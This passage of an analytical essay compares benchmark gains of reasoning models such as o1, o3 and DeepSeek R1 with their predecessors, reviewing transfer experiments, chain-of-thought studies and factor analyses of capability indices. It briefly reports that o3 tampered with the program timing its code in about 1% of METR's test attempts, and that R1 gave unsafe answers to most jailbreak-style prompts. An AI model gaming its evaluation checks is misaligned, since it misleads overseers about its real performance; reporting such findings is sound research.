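R1 scored lower than V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA and on IF-Eval, which checks whether an answer meets formatting requirements. DeepSeek's paper praises R1's IF-Eval result and mentions "improvements" in one passage, but says in another that V3 is better at following instructions. V3's IF-Eval score was 2.8 points higher, which supports the second passage, though the difference is small enough to count as flat.

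Contamination probably doesn't explain the gains in mathematics. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, and also tested the models on the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1's training. On average, V3 solved 3.3 of the 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3. That is a logit gain of about 2.4, larger than the 1.8 on the 2024 contest. GPT-4o solved 2 problems and o1 solved 12. Differences of eight and ten problems are far too large to be luck, even on a test of only 15.

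The 19 do not include safety tests, on which OpenAI's reasoning model did better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek's did worse than V3. On StrongReject, which uses common tricks to get a model to answer harmful requests, o1 scored 0.72 and GPT-4o 0.22, where higher is safer. On DeepSeek's own collection of such tricks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and V3 36.4%, without the external filter that DeepSeek recommends. A developer's other training choices evidently matter more on these tests than whether the model reasons.

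### o3 against o1

Fewer scores that can be compared with o1's are available for o3, which was released in April 2025. The scores below come from OpenAI, DeepSeek, and launch coverage by the technology site Beebom and the trade publication R&D World.

| Test | o1 | o3 | Logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9% | 69.1% | 0.85 |
| PersonQA, correct answers | 47% | 59% | 0.48 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7% | 83.3% | 0.47 |
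| MMMU | 78.2% | 82.9% | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 47% | 49% | 0.08 |

All five scores rose, though SimpleQA rose by less than the 3-point margin. A participation ratio would be misleading here because the list has no mathematics test. AIME had little room left to show gains by then, and Beebom describes it as nearly saturated. OpenAI's most striking score, 98.4% on the 2025 contest, came from o3 using a Python interpreter. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) warns against comparing such results with those of models without tools.

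The biggest gain in the table, 20 points, is in repairing software, where o1 had improved little. This gain, too, measures the model and its tools together. o1 couldn't run code or edit files, so OpenAI's testers used a separate program to turn its answers into software changes. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, and it ran an average of 37 commands on each fault.

The size of o3's accuracy gain on PersonQA depends on which o1 score is used as the baseline. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* by OpenAI (2025) reports 59% for o3 and 47% for o1, a gain of 12 points. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 55% for o1, which would make the gain 4 points. o3's hallucination rate on the same test was 33%, about double o1's 16%. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. The figures only partly support this explanation. Correct and false answers add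 up to 92% for o3 and 63% for o1, so o3 did answer far more often, but about 64% of its answers were correct, compared with about 75% of o1's.

The result led to dozens of headlines about o3's hallucinations. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that it deserved this attention, because PersonQA is an internal test and OpenAI had shared no further details about it. On SimpleQA, which is public, the hallucination rate rose less, from 44% to 51%.

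o3 was no better than o1 at resolving conflicts between instructions. Of the nine tests, two rose by more than 3 points, two fell by more than 3 and five stayed level. Outside experts whom OpenAI consulted were more positive. They found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks and did especially well in programming, business consulting and creative ideas. If that is right, o3 improved on some work with no answer key. But OpenAI published neither the number of tasks nor the results by field.

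### Independent tests

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, keeps the questions for its leaderboards private, which makes contamination unlikely. When it added the first o1 models in 2024, o1-mini and o1-preview took the top two places in coding. o1-preview also came first in following precise instructions and in Spanish, ahead of GPT-4o. These results are evidence that the improvement was broad, although a first place doesn't show how large the lead was. Riley Goodside, who wrote Scale AI's account, found in his own use that the o1 models tended to ignore clear instructions about how to solve a problem.

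Votes by ordinary users suggest that the gain on everyday requests was small. On Chatbot Arena, o1-preview was rated 1,355 and the latest GPT-4o 1,324. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 31-point lead means users would choose o1-preview's answer about 54% of the time. Raters had preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts. The two comparisons used different prompts and voters, and many everyday requests are too easy to reveal differences between good models, but the smaller preference for o1-preview is consistent with the MMLU and DROP results. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, o1-preview scored 21%, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

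*Reasoning Model Evaluations* sorts tests of the o1 models into those that show improvement and those that don't. Ten of its entries report results for these models from someone other than OpenAI. Six of the ten show improvement and four show none. The six cover programming (two entries), planning (two), finding software vulnerabilities (one) and a Japanese licensing exam for X-ray work (one). According to the website, researchers tend to pick tasks on which they expect progress and may not report failures, so the true share of tests showing improvement could be lower.

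Three of the four disappointing results come from agent tests, in which the model uses tools to work through a task in many steps: CyBench (security challenges), CORE-Bench (reproducing published computations) and GAIA (questions that require browsing and other tools). Two of these comparisons are unfair to o1 because they use the smaller o1-mini. On CORE-Bench, o1-mini scored 24.4% and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.8%. On GAIA, o1-mini scored 37%, slightly above the full GPT-4o's 35%. The fourth result comes from a test of learning an artificial grammar from examples, where o1-preview's step-by-step reasoning reduced its accuracy by 36.3%. People also tend to do worse at such tasks when they try to put the pattern into words.

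The positive results also have limits. o1-preview solved 97.8% of standard problems in Blocksworld, where the model plans how to restack blocks, far more than earlier language models. It solved 52.8% when researchers disguised the same problems with unfamiliar words, and it solved 23.6% of problems that needed longer plans. In the X-ray exam, law and regulations was the only subject with a statistically significant gain, and GPT-4o had scored below the pass mark in it. This differs from the pattern in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's tables, though it is only one exam.

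METR, which had early access to o3, ran the main independent check of the model. It estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half of human work. According to the OpenAI system card, that was above METR's projection from earlier models. o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts, for example by tampering with the program that timed its code. METR counted successful cheating as failure.

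None of these reports or outside tests measures translation, although GPT-3's release included six translation tests. OpenAI's multilingual MMLU doesn't test it because people have already translated the questions the model answers. No one graded writing as long as a chapter or a full report either. The evidence on writing comes from human or automatic raters who chose between short answers.

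## Why some training changes lift everything and others lift mathematics and code

GPT-4's gains, which came mainly from pretraining, were more even across tasks than those of o1 and R1. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both adjust the parameters of a single network, so either could improve performance on every task at once. The gains differed partly because the two kinds of training reward different things, and partly because only some tasks benefit from a long chain of thought.

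### How better prediction spreads

In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising p from 25% to 50% lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69.

Training lowers the average loss over text that may include a court judgment, a recipe and some Python. Predicting the end of "The defendant appealed because the judge had excluded the" is easier with grammar, a record of who did what, and some facts about trials. The first two also help with recipes and biology textbooks, so learning them lowers the loss on almost all text. A larger network trained on more text learns these shared skills better and has room for more facts about each subject. Scores in law, medicine and history can then rise together, although nobody trained the model specifically for those exams.

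### How rewards for correct answers narrow the target

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an answer that a program can check. In a typical experiment, which Huan and Li describe with their colleagues in a study of transfer from mathematics, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt can be up to 16,000 tokens long. A program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

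advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore learns from problems that it can already solve sometimes and that a program can grade.

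Nobody can write a program that reliably grades short stories, so this training doesn't directly teach the model to write them. Its stories can improve only if something it learns from mathematics also helps with writing stories. This is possible because the same network does both, and habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach are not specific to mathematics.

### Where written steps help

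A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it must find the whole solution within that limit. Writing out steps lets it store an intermediate result and use it later, which helps most when each step depends on the one before. It helps much less when the model hasn't learned a fact it needs.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested how far this holds for models prompted to reason step by step. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, in 1,218 experiments. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, scores averaged 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

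The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, while scores on tests of common sense and reading barely changed. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues studied why chain of thought helps by separating planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a plan as a formal program, then either give the answer at once, work through the program step by step, or pass it to software to run. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain from chain of thought. Working through the program helped more, and running it with software usually helped most. Chain of thought thus seems to help mainly by letting the model keep track of a calculation.

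Long calculations also magnify small improvements in reliability. If a problem has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 36% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 82%. The same improvement adds only 4 points on a one-step question. The gains are much closer in logits, at 2.08 for the 20-step problems and 1.65 for the one-step question, so the number of steps alone can't explain why o1 gained 3.34 on AIME and 0.30 on MMLU. The individual steps must also have improved more in mathematics, or the MMLU questions must depend more on facts that extra steps can't supply.

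### What changed when developers trained models to reason

Sprague and colleagues, who studied prompts, suggested that models fine-tuned for reasoning might benefit on more tasks. Later results partly support this. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that asking Llama 3.1 to reason first lowered its accuracy at judging research ideas from 30.02% to 27.38%. Qwen3, a model trained to reason, improved by about 5 points with thinking turned on, and GPT-5 improved by less each time its thinking budget grew.

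In an essay published nearly a year after o1, Epoch AI averaged the scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on each benchmark in its database. Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. The near-zero gains that Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics and logic therefore don't carry over to trained reasoning models. However, benchmarks tend to use questions with clear answers, the kind these models are trained on.

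The exceptions in Epoch AI's data only partly fit the theory that gains are larger where answers are easy to check. Reasoning models showed little advantage on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. But they did better on VPCT, another test that involves images, and several of them beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. Easy checking makes a large gain more likely, but it doesn't reliably predict which benchmarks will have one.

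### Eight tasks that require reasoning

Gains vary even among tasks that require step-by-step work. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared four conventional models with five reasoning models on eight tasks: two sets of contest mathematics, science, calendar planning, mazes, spatial relations and two hard search problems. The reasoning models had an advantage on all eight.

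Reasoning models had a very large advantage on 3SAT, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 96.1% of these problems, o1 88.9% and R1 81.3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, solved 12.9%. A 3SAT answer is easy to check, so a model can try possibilities and reject the bad ones. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, confirming that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it. Even the best models' accuracy on this problem fell quickly as the number of cities grew.

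The reasoning models scored over 25% higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that physics problems often need several simple mathematical steps, while the other two subjects depend more on knowledge. The models used more tokens on chemistry questions than on physics questions and still did worse, so longer reasoning did not close the gap.

The researchers also asked how much of the reasoning models' advantage a simpler method could reproduce. They ran each conventional model five times and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On GPQA Diamond, the weakest conventional model came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average. They took this as a sign that simpler training might have been enough. But the narrow gap is weak evidence, because GPQA questions have four options and five random guesses would include the right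 one 76% of the time, about what the best reasoning models scored. The gap stayed wide on 3SAT and contest mathematics, where guessing doesn't work.

Familiarity with older problems may explain part of the reasoning models' advantage in mathematics. All of them did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the contests from 1983 to 2024, by 7 to 30 points. Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model, fell further, from 40% to 1%.

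### Training on mathematics alone

Released models combine many kinds of training, so the cleanest evidence on transfer comes from experiments that train on one subject and test on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, limited to those with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores on twelve tests.

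| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (4) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and facts (4) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

Both methods improved mathematics, but only reinforcement learning improved all three groups. Its twelve logit gains have a median of 0.54 and a participation ratio of 0.55, close to the 0.51 and 0.53 for R1's gains over V3. The tests differ, so the match may be partly luck, but training on mathematics alone can evidently produce gains about as broad as those of a released reasoning model.

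Huan and colleagues found a similar split among existing open-weight models. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning in their main comparison did worse than their base models, while four of the five trained with reinforcement learning did better. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, so reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to how much each method changes the original model. When asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning model made 14 word choices that the original would have ranked differently. The fine-tuned model made 158, many of them words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that belong in a mathematical solution. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own writing, so it has less to change. The paper's revised abstract attributes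 the transfer mainly to training on a model's own output, whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning.

Some of the measured transfer is probably not improved reasoning. ACPBench, a multiple-choice planning test, rose from 10.7% to over 65% with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The low starting score suggests that, before this training, the model often failed to answer in the required form. Without ACPBench, the average on other reasoning tests rose by only about 1 point with supervised fine-tuning and about 10 with reinforcement learning. Answer format probably affects the measured losses too. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether information is made up. Guessing would score about 50%, so forgetting facts would not by itself explain the result.

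### Longer training and a toy arithmetic game

The poor results for supervised fine-tuning also depended on stopping training early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-14B base on 20,480 mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, they too saw weak transfer. Over eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically dipped, recovered and then rose above their starting level.

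They then varied the training data. One version kept the teacher model's long chain of thought, another kept only the short final solution, and a third replaced mathematics with long reasoning about Countdown, a toy arithmetic game.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics, long reasoning | Mathematics, short solutions | Countdown, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 41.7% |
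| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 43.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| IF-Eval | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 61.3% |

Countdown contains no chemistry or programming, yet training on reasoning about it improved results in both science and code. It also led to better results on the first three tests than training on short mathematics solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model had learned procedures such as backtracking and checking, not just mathematical content. These procedures helped less with broad knowledge and didn't help with following instructions. Training on the short solutions gave better results on IF-Eval and on open-ended requests.

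Training on long mathematical reasoning raised scores by 2.42 logits on AIME, between 0.59 and 0.78 on code, science and general knowledge, and 0.21 on IF-Eval. The order of these gains resembles that of o1 and R1, even though the training data contained only mathematics. Transfer was weaker in less capable base models, some of which copied the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. Training on long reasoning also increased harmful answers much more than training on short solutions did.

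### Experiments that found little transfer

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer from reinforcement learning than Huan and colleagues did. They compared the scores of 18 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the areas each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. A few extreme results affect these averages, but the medians show the same pattern, with a rise of 1.7 points and a fall of 2.5. Only six of the 18 models improved outside their training areas.

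Training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other. Models trained on one or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. In a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on 40,000 mathematics problems raised mathematics scores by about 3 points and lowered the other scores by nearly 2.

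The models' starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a raw pretrained model, which still had to learn reasoning habits and answer formats. Most of the models Hu and colleagues studied had already learned to follow instructions, and several had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning. If models learn the transferable habits early in training, later rounds would mostly add skill in the trained subject. That would fit the results of both studies, including Hu and colleagues' finding that the gap between trained and untrained areas widened as training continued. But Hu and colleagues' model was also much smaller, so the two studies don't settle whether starting point or size matters more.

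### Reasoning training measured as extra computation

Epoch AI's essay puts the effects of reasoning training and pretraining on the same scale. It plots the benchmark scores of a family of conventional models against the computation used to pretrain them, fits an S-shaped curve, and finds the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score. The compute-equivalent gain is the computation at that point divided by the amount used for the reasoning model's conventional counterpart.

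GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the computation. Epoch AI estimates that the gains of early reasoning models were equivalent to around a tenfold increase in pretraining computation on GPQA Diamond, the hardest MATH problems and a practice version of AIME. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget, the gain on the practice AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

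The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training differs fourfold between mathematics and science, and is near 1 (no benefit) on some writing tasks. A larger pretraining run would have the same gain on every benchmark, so reasoning training does not act exactly like one. But the contrast between mathematics and science may be smaller on this scale than in logits, because some benchmarks respond more steeply than others to any improvement. The estimates are too rough to determine how much smaller. For the Claude models they range from 1 to 100, and they depend on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI is also unsure which conventional model to compare o3 with.

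### Thinking on and thinking off

Some models let users turn extended thinking on or off. Both settings use the same trained model, so the difference in scores comes from thinking time. The comparison doesn't show the full effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in either setting. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which compares both settings of Claude on questions about what other people believe, warns that Claude with thinking off is not the same as its base model.

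Epoch AI used the switch to split Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over its predecessor. The improvement with thinking off reflects training, and the further improvement with thinking on reflects thinking time. Training and thinking time contributed about equally. Because their effects multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean about a threefold gain from each. The split is approximate because, even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one. Turning thinking on multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

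The benefit of thinking depends on a question's difficulty as well as its subject. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and R1 with V3, on puzzles of increasing complexity. The non-thinking models did as well or better on the simplest puzzles, thinking helped on those of medium complexity, and all the models failed on the hardest. A benchmark with only easy or impossible questions would therefore show no benefit from thinking, whatever its subject.

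Comparisons between different models can be badly misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that o1, o3 and R1 scored about 2 points below chat models at emotional support. The researchers first claimed that reasoning training had made models worse at it, but they retracted the claim after 11 comparisons, each between thinking on and thinking off in the same model, found no effect.

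The same caution applies to an apparent gain on Japanese riddles, a task far from mathematics. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), 19 reasoning models solved 19.25% of 201 riddles and 16 other models solved 9.42%, so the reasoning models' odds of success were about 2.3 times as high. Part of the difference may come from other improvements, because newer models also did better in general.

### Rewards for work without an answer key

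Rewarding more kinds of work can widen the gains. DeepSeek did this with a helpfulness reward in R1's final round of training, and this reward produced the model's lead over V3 on open-ended requests.

Other researchers have looked for hard judgements with recorded outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models to compare research ideas. On another team's test set, Qwen3 scored 20.06% with reasoning before fine-tuning and 63.43% after supervised fine-tuning on direct answers. Four versions trained with reasoning and reinforcement learning scored between 56.46% and 67.49%, two above the direct-answer model and two below. Training improved results on a task far from mathematics, but most of the gain didn't require reinforcement learning.

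Rewarding a model on questions outside mathematics doesn't necessarily make it better at the subjects those questions cover. Hu and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 questions from other fields, leaving out mathematics, code and simple recall. It improved significantly in mathematics and got significantly worse on their tests of knowledge-based reasoning. They suggest that legal, medical and financial questions have too little in common for practice on some to help with others. One model that other developers had trained on finance fell from 64.18% to 48.39% on a test of checking statements against tables.

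Developers are still trying to improve models on tasks that are hard to verify. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where entrants write full proofs, included general techniques for such tasks. But an improvement in a released model wouldn't show that these techniques caused it. Balachandran and colleagues left social and common-sense reasoning out of their study, noting that reported gains there could come from better training on human feedback instead of longer reasoning. To separate the two, researchers would need copies of the model from before and after each stage of training, which companies rarely release.

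## What capability indices and factor analysis show about common movement

Training experiments compare a few models at a time, but researchers can also compare hundreds of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks and ask how much of the variation in their scores a single number explains. A landmark release can reasonably be described as a common shock if one number explains nearly all of that variation, but not if mathematics, coding and reading scores vary separately.

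### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. Half a unit of extra capability raises the score from 50% to 62% if the slope is 1, and to 82% if the slope is 3.

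The researchers had only about a fifth of the possible scores, because most models were tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if both share benchmarks with other models. The fitting procedure did not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

Epoch AI rescales the capabilities for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model and refits everything when new results arrive, so old scores can change slightly. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

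### The pattern that a pure common shock would leave

Taking the logit of both sides of the formula removes the S-shaped curve:

logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Subtracting the old model's logit from the new one's then removes the difficulty:

logit gain = slope × (new capability − old capability)

The term in brackets is the same for every benchmark, so if a release raises only general capability, each benchmark's logit gain is proportional to its slope. A capability gain of 0.5 units adds 0.5 logits on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 1.5 logits on one with a slope of 3, regardless of how difficult either benchmark is.

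A pure common shock can thus produce uneven gains. If four benchmarks have slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, a common shock of any size gives a participation ratio of 0.57, close to the 0.59 for o1 and 0.53 for R1. The slopes act as the loadings in the one-factor model described earlier, so the test is again whether slopes fitted on other releases predict which benchmarks gained most at the release being tested. The slopes have to come from other releases because a large gain in mathematics at the tested release would make the mathematics slopes look steep.

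Ho and colleagues don't print their fitted slopes, but MMLU and DROP allow a rough test of whether the slopes are stable, because scores on both are available for GPT-4 and o1. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4's index score is 13.2 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and o1's is 13.9 above GPT-4o's. If the slopes were stable, o1's gains should have been about 5% larger than GPT-4's, or 1.05 logits on MMLU and 0.90 on DROP. The actual gains were about 0.5 and 0.58. R1 also gained less than predicted on MMLU. Its index score is 6.6 points above V3's, which predicts a gain of 0.50 logits, but it gained 0.25.

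So o1 and R1 seem to have improved less on general tests than a common shock of that size would imply, and more elsewhere. The result is fragile, though. If 5% of MMLU's answer key were wrong, o1's gain would be about three-quarters of the prediction instead of half. The index score for GPT-3.5 Turbo is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 105 to 118. If the true score were 105, the prediction for MMLU would fall to 0.66, and the two corrections together would remove the shortfall.

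Mathematics benchmarks may also have steep slopes, in which case a common shock would produce part of their large gains. In data that Epoch AI published to illustrate the index, GPT-5 nano scores 138.8 overall and 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini scores 142.0 and 19%. That is about 0.31 logits per index point, four times the rate for MMLU between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. o1's gain on AIME was about seven times its gain on MMLU, so a similar slope for AIME would explain a good part of the difference. But this estimate uses only two models, both reasoning models, and their training in mathematics may explain the steep slope. A proper test would need slopes fitted on conventional models.

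The prediction also depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line fitted about equally well. In that version, a common shock produces gains that are proportional to the slopes when measured in percentage points instead of logits. So only large departures from the predicted pattern are strong evidence.

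### How much one factor explains

The simplest evidence for a general factor is that different benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These figures follow the summary on Epoch AI's page, though one passage there reverses them. A model that ranks high on one mathematics benchmark usually ranks high in coding, almost as reliably as on another mathematics benchmark.

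Principal component analysis summarizes all the benchmarks at once. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, and each later component accounts for the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied this method to the data behind the index. He kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with values from similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest, between 0.19 and 0.30, belonged to tests of science, contest mathematics, programming, computer-aided design and games, so the component isn't just a mathematics score.

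Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a much larger share, 79.4%. The data came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model with the same harness. Zhu used the 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning-effort setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Zhu's figure is probably higher because the data were cleaner and the tests less varied. The main analysis had no missing scores to fill in and no tests with images, while Burnham's included video and computer use.

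Both percentages depend on the tests and models in the sample, so neither describes AI models in general. The number of further factors is even less certain. According to Zhu, one earlier study of 29 models found three factors, and another of 60 models found eight using a more permissive rule for keeping factors.

A single capability estimate for each model also predicts its individual scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' fitted formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Their capability estimate accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, while scores on single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%. The time horizon result is stronger evidence because the time horizon was not among the scores they fitted.

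Zhu tested prediction more strictly by leaving out each of four benchmarks of professional or tool-using work in turn. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the missing one, and three factors raised this to 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees. Any further dimensions in these scores add little to a forecast.

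Larger samples of open models show a similar pattern. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, using their answers to individual questions. It tested how well different factor structures distinguished right from wrong answers in held-out data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. This suggests that the benchmarks have a lot in common, but that each also measures something the others don't.

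These results don't show that the shared factor moves in jumps. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), as summarised by Ho and colleagues, found that a handful of components explain much of the variation. They also found that within some model families these components rise smoothly, increasing linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

### "Claudiness", and why one factor might exist

Burnham's second component gives positive weight to simulated office work, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". The component is only slightly larger than one from random data would be.

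The second component doesn't separate reasoning models from conventional ones. The five models that score lowest on it are GPT-5 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models, and three versions of GPT-4o, which are not. If reasoning training had created a separate kind of ability, one might expect it to show up here. The effect of reasoning training could instead be part of the first component, because reasoning models are mostly newer and newer models score higher on nearly everything.

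Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

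He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and tool use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, though not conclusive, since training on one industry's tasks might also help with others. To test the explanations, he proposes an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. If its scores still follow the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so it is hard to tell what would count as unusual.

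The transfer experiments partly support both explanations. Training on the Countdown game improved performance in science and programming, as one would expect in a deep world. But Hu and colleagues found that most of the models they studied got worse outside the areas they had trained on. The two worlds may also describe different stages of training. Burnham cites pretraining on general text as an example of the deep world, because it improved performance on tasks that had previously needed specialised models, while later training on chosen tasks looks more contingent.

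In the deep world, one discovery is enough to cause another broad jump, whereas in the contingent world, many separate improvements have to reach customers in the same release. That can happen when releases are far apart, but more frequent releases would shrink the jump.

### How a shared trend imitates a shared jump

Correlations between scores are weak evidence about jumps because nearly all scores rise over time. Suppose scores on two benchmarks each improve by 1 logit a year, plus a random deviation at each release with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. The deviations on the two benchmarks are unrelated, so there are no jumps common to both. Across models released evenly over five years, the two sets of scores would still have a correlation of about 0.96. Across models released within the same six months, the correlation would be only about 0.19.

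Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend partly on the range of models compared. Models on METR's time-horizon chart run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Zhu estimated how much of the general factor is a trend over time by subtracting the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts. This lowered the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per effort setting, the share had a larger drop, 24 points from 90%. Kearns had earlier made a similar adjustment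 for model size on a leaderboard of open models, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

A substantial common factor therefore seems to remain, but it doesn't necessarily reflect jumps. Among models released in the same month, a large one usually beats a small one on most tests, and a model that thinks for longer usually beats the same model given less time to think. These differences produce correlations even when the best available model hasn't changed. Finding shared jumps requires comparing each record-setting model with the previous one, subtracting the improvement that the trend predicts for each benchmark, and checking whether the remainders are correlated across benchmarks. The factor studies analyze the scores themselves instead of these changes.

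### Record steps on the index

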